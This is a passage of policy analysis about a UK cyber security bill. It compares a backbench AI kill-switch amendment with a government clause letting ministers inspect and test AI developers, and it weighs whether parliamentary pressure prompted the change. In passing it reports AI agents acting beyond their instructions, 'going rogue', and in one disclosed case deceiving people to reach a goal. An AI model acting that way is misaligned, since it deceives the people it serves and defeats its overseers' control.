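On 12 October, a month after the refusal, the AI minister announced a change in the government's plans for the bill. In the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-enabled cyber attacks and "loss of control" of AI systems, possibly through a way to identify and report near misses. The rest of the statement covered measures that did not depend on the bill, including plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm and wider use of AI to find weaknesses in government systems.

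The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment's purpose as helping the government find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) described much broader powers, which would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to test their models, and penalise those that refused. Smith expected peers to debate the clause at report stage on Monday 26 October.

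The bill then returned to the Commons, which considered the Lords amendments on 24 November. Four days later the bill was still going through Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The clause had therefore not yet reached the fourth level of effect, enacted text.

### How the two proposals compare

The table sets NC12 beside the government's clause as Smith and Telecompaper describe it.

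| | NC12 | Government clause |
|---|---|---|
| When ministers can act | When AI contributes to a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Very broad discretion |
| Who must comply | Data centre operators | AI companies, including developers that count as critical suppliers |
| What ministers can do | Order a shutdown | Inspect companies, test systems and require developers to test models |
| Reach abroad | Foreign models, but only in British data centres | Companies anywhere in the world |
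| Penalties | A criminal offence for breaking the rules on preparation | Sanctions for refusing to comply |
| Reporting | Ministers report to Parliament after each shutdown and every six months | Aims to improve understanding of AI incidents, with details to follow in regulations |
| Description of the danger | Names superintelligence once | Narayan's announcement refers to "loss of control" |

The clause reaches foreign developers through their customers. If a British energy company relies on an American model, the developer could become a critical supplier under the bill. Smith thinks this could also apply when a company builds on an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run such a model, so its developer may not know who the users are.

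NC12 would have let ministers switch off a system during an attack, but not examine it beforehand. The government's clause could reveal a dangerous ability before anyone is hurt, but Smith does not list a shutdown among its powers. In an emergency, ministers might be able to use Part 4 of the bill, which lets them give directions to regulated companies on national security grounds.

The clause also addresses a problem Des Browne had raised when arguing for a ban: companies choose whether to let the AI Security Institute test their models. Narayan's statement shows how fragile that arrangement was, since the government had spent weeks working with AI companies and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. A legal power to test would let ministers insist on testing if a company refused.

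### Whether backbenchers caused the change

The government must have decided on its AI clause between 17 June, when the bill reached the Lords, and early October. It tabled the clause only a week after announcing that it was considering one. Drafting and cabinet committee approval take time, so officials probably began work before the announcement.

Work on the AI clauses may also have begun before the biggest show of parliamentary support, a letter asking Andy Burnham for a ban on superintelligence. The letter came three days after the government told reporters that it was exploring narrower action. It probably didn't start the work, though it could have sped it up or strengthened Narayan's position with colleagues.

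NC12 and the peers' amendments came early enough to have had an influence. However, a lot else happened in the same months.

After several incidents involving AI agents, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advised companies in August on how to contain them. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations to isolate and supervise their agents and limit the agents' access. Financial regulators had also issued warnings after AI companies and the AI Security Institute disclosed how models could act unprompted, in one case by deceiving people to reach a goal (Pinsent Masons). The former Anthropic researcher's warning of extinction followed in September.

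Incidents and official warnings fit the government's stated reasons well. Narayan told MPs that the risk that agents will "act beyond their instructions" grows as people use them more widely and supervise them less. The United States was working on the same problem without any pressure from British MPs. A day after the government tabled its clause, three American agencies issued voluntary advice on preparing for and reporting incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

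MI5 had already included loss of control over AI among possible future threats in October 2025, according to the House of Lords Library, but the government still let the bill leave the Commons eight months later without a clause on frontier AI. Such warnings could explain the change only if they had become more urgent or ministers had become more receptive.

Burnham's arrival in July may have made ministers more receptive. He broke up the technology department and moved its responsibility for AI to the Cabinet Office, with a more senior AI minister. He also set up an AI taskforce that reports directly to him. The reorganisation seems to have made AI a higher priority, although experts quoted by Pinsent Masons had feared it would delay the bill, partly because responsibility for cyber security went to a different department. Narayan had also been AI minister under Starmer, so a change of minister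 can't explain the new policy. The change of prime minister might explain it, though Burnham's government had also rejected the kill switch.

Labour had also made its own promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, but Starmer left office without introducing a bill to keep it. A new government that wanted to act quickly could use the cyber bill. This makes the clause less surprising but doesn't explain why it came in October.

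Some interventions came too late to have prompted the clause. On 16 November, four weeks after the government tabled its amendment, a Lords committee complained that the bill fell short of the security standards Britain needed (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) followed on 29 November. The two are the institute's directors and may have given ministers similar advice in private before October, but the letter is not evidence that they did.

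The content of the clause suggests that Sobel did not influence it. Its purpose differs from that of NC12 and follows from the government's objection to a kill switch. Ministers had argued that acting only inside Britain would achieve little, and then proposed a power that reaches developers abroad. Narayan's interest in near misses is closer to Spencer's amendment from February, and his wish to share the lessons of AI incidents is closer to Amendment 6. These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because engineers in aviation and other industries have long collected reports of near misses. Spencer is also a frontbencher, so a concession to him would not count as a success for backbenchers.

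Ministers gave members little credit when they announced the change. Narayan did not mention Sobel, Clement-Jones or the letter, and promised only to consider proposals "with parliamentarians", technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry them out. Oliver Dowden had given the Huawei rebels much more credit in 2020. Narayan's silence doesn't show that members had no influence, since a minister who has just refused a proposal has a reason not to thank the people who made it.

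Peers probably influenced the timing more than the content. The government often loses votes in the Lords, and with report stage approaching, ministers would have had to respond to an AI amendment even if they had no plan. Tabling their own clause a week earlier meant they could offer wavering peers an alternative. But ministers who wanted the power for their own reasons would have faced the same deadline, because report stage was the bill's last major amending stage. The department's handling strategy for the bill might show which explanation is right.

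On the evidence so far, the kill-switch campaign won attention but not the power it asked for. The government clause changes policy, but it counts as a concession only if pressure from members helped produce it. That pressure seems likely to have helped somewhat, though the incidents and the change of prime minister explain more of the change.

### A closer match in the same bill

Another change to the bill looks more like a response to a backbencher. Iain Duncan Smith, who had helped lead the revolts over betting machines and Huawei, was worried about a part of the bill that would let British authorities share information with other countries. In the June debate he argued that China could use it to pursue dissidents. He gave the example of Jimmy Lai, the British publisher imprisoned in Hong Kong, and also mentioned Ryan Cornelius, a British businessman who has been detained in Dubai for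 18 years.

Duncan Smith's amendment would have banned sharing information with any country that the government judged unable to guarantee a fair trial. In October, along with the AI clause, the government proposed to restrict sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes allies, which would exclude China and the United Arab Emirates.

The government went further than Duncan Smith had asked in one respect. His test would have allowed sharing with Japan, for example, if ministers thought its courts fair, but the government's list leaves Japan out. A fixed list also spares ministers the awkwardness of publicly judging other countries' courts. Duncan Smith had wanted those judgements reported to Parliament every year.

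Duncan Smith's influence is more likely than Sobel's, because the October restriction deals with the same provision as Duncan Smith's amendment and removes the danger he described, whereas the AI clause has a different purpose from NC12. This does not prove that he caused the change. He pointed out in the debate that existing rules already prevented this kind of sharing outside the EU, so officials may have decided on their own to stay closer to those rules. He was also a Conservative facing a large Labour majority, so he could not threaten the government with defeat in the Commons.

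His request was much easier to grant because it cost companies nothing and did not change the rest of the bill. NC12 would have required data centres to install new equipment and hold regular exercises. It might also have made investors nervous by allowing a minister to close a data centre.

Another limit of the AI clause is that a British power to inspect American developers does not make Britain less dependent on them. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the same objection to the peers' proposal. The campaign for digital sovereignty is concerned with this dependence. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft together had 70 to 80 per cent of the public cloud market, and that the American government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

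### The complaint about scrutiny

Smith mainly objected that ministers had proposed wide powers over a major industry with almost no time for debate. They tabled the clause only a week before the Lords were expected to debate it. MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill in June, so no Commons committee had examined the clause line by line or taken evidence on it.

The complaint is largely justified, although Smith overstated it by suggesting that 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to examine the clause. MPs had another chance on 24 November, when they could accept, change or reject what the Lords had done. But such debates are short and cover all the Lords amendments, and MPs had to consider the clause as part of a bill that most of them wanted to pass.

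Ministers had offered a partial answer before Smith's article appeared. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised to work through the detail with members, technical experts and the organisations affected. The government will also have to consult industry on the later regulations. This may give companies a real say, but members will have less of one, because Parliament can normally only approve or reject regulations, not amend them.

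Peers were already uneasy about how much the bill left to ministers. One of Clement-Jones's amendments would have removed ministers' power to alter part of the future Act by regulation, as a Lords committee on delegated powers had recommended (UK Parliament). That amendment concerned official reports on how the rules were working, which matter much less than the inspection of AI companies.

Smith also feared that the clause would make developers slower to release their models in Britain. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. These delays predate the clause, so they aren't evidence of its effect. But a late release could matter for security, because defenders use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers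 do. The government's own pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments.

The clause's effect on developers will depend on the regulations. Ministers could limit testing to the few models that essential services rely on, or extend it to any developer with a customer in a regulated industry. Backbenchers who want a stricter law can still press for the wider version, but they will no longer be able to amend the text.
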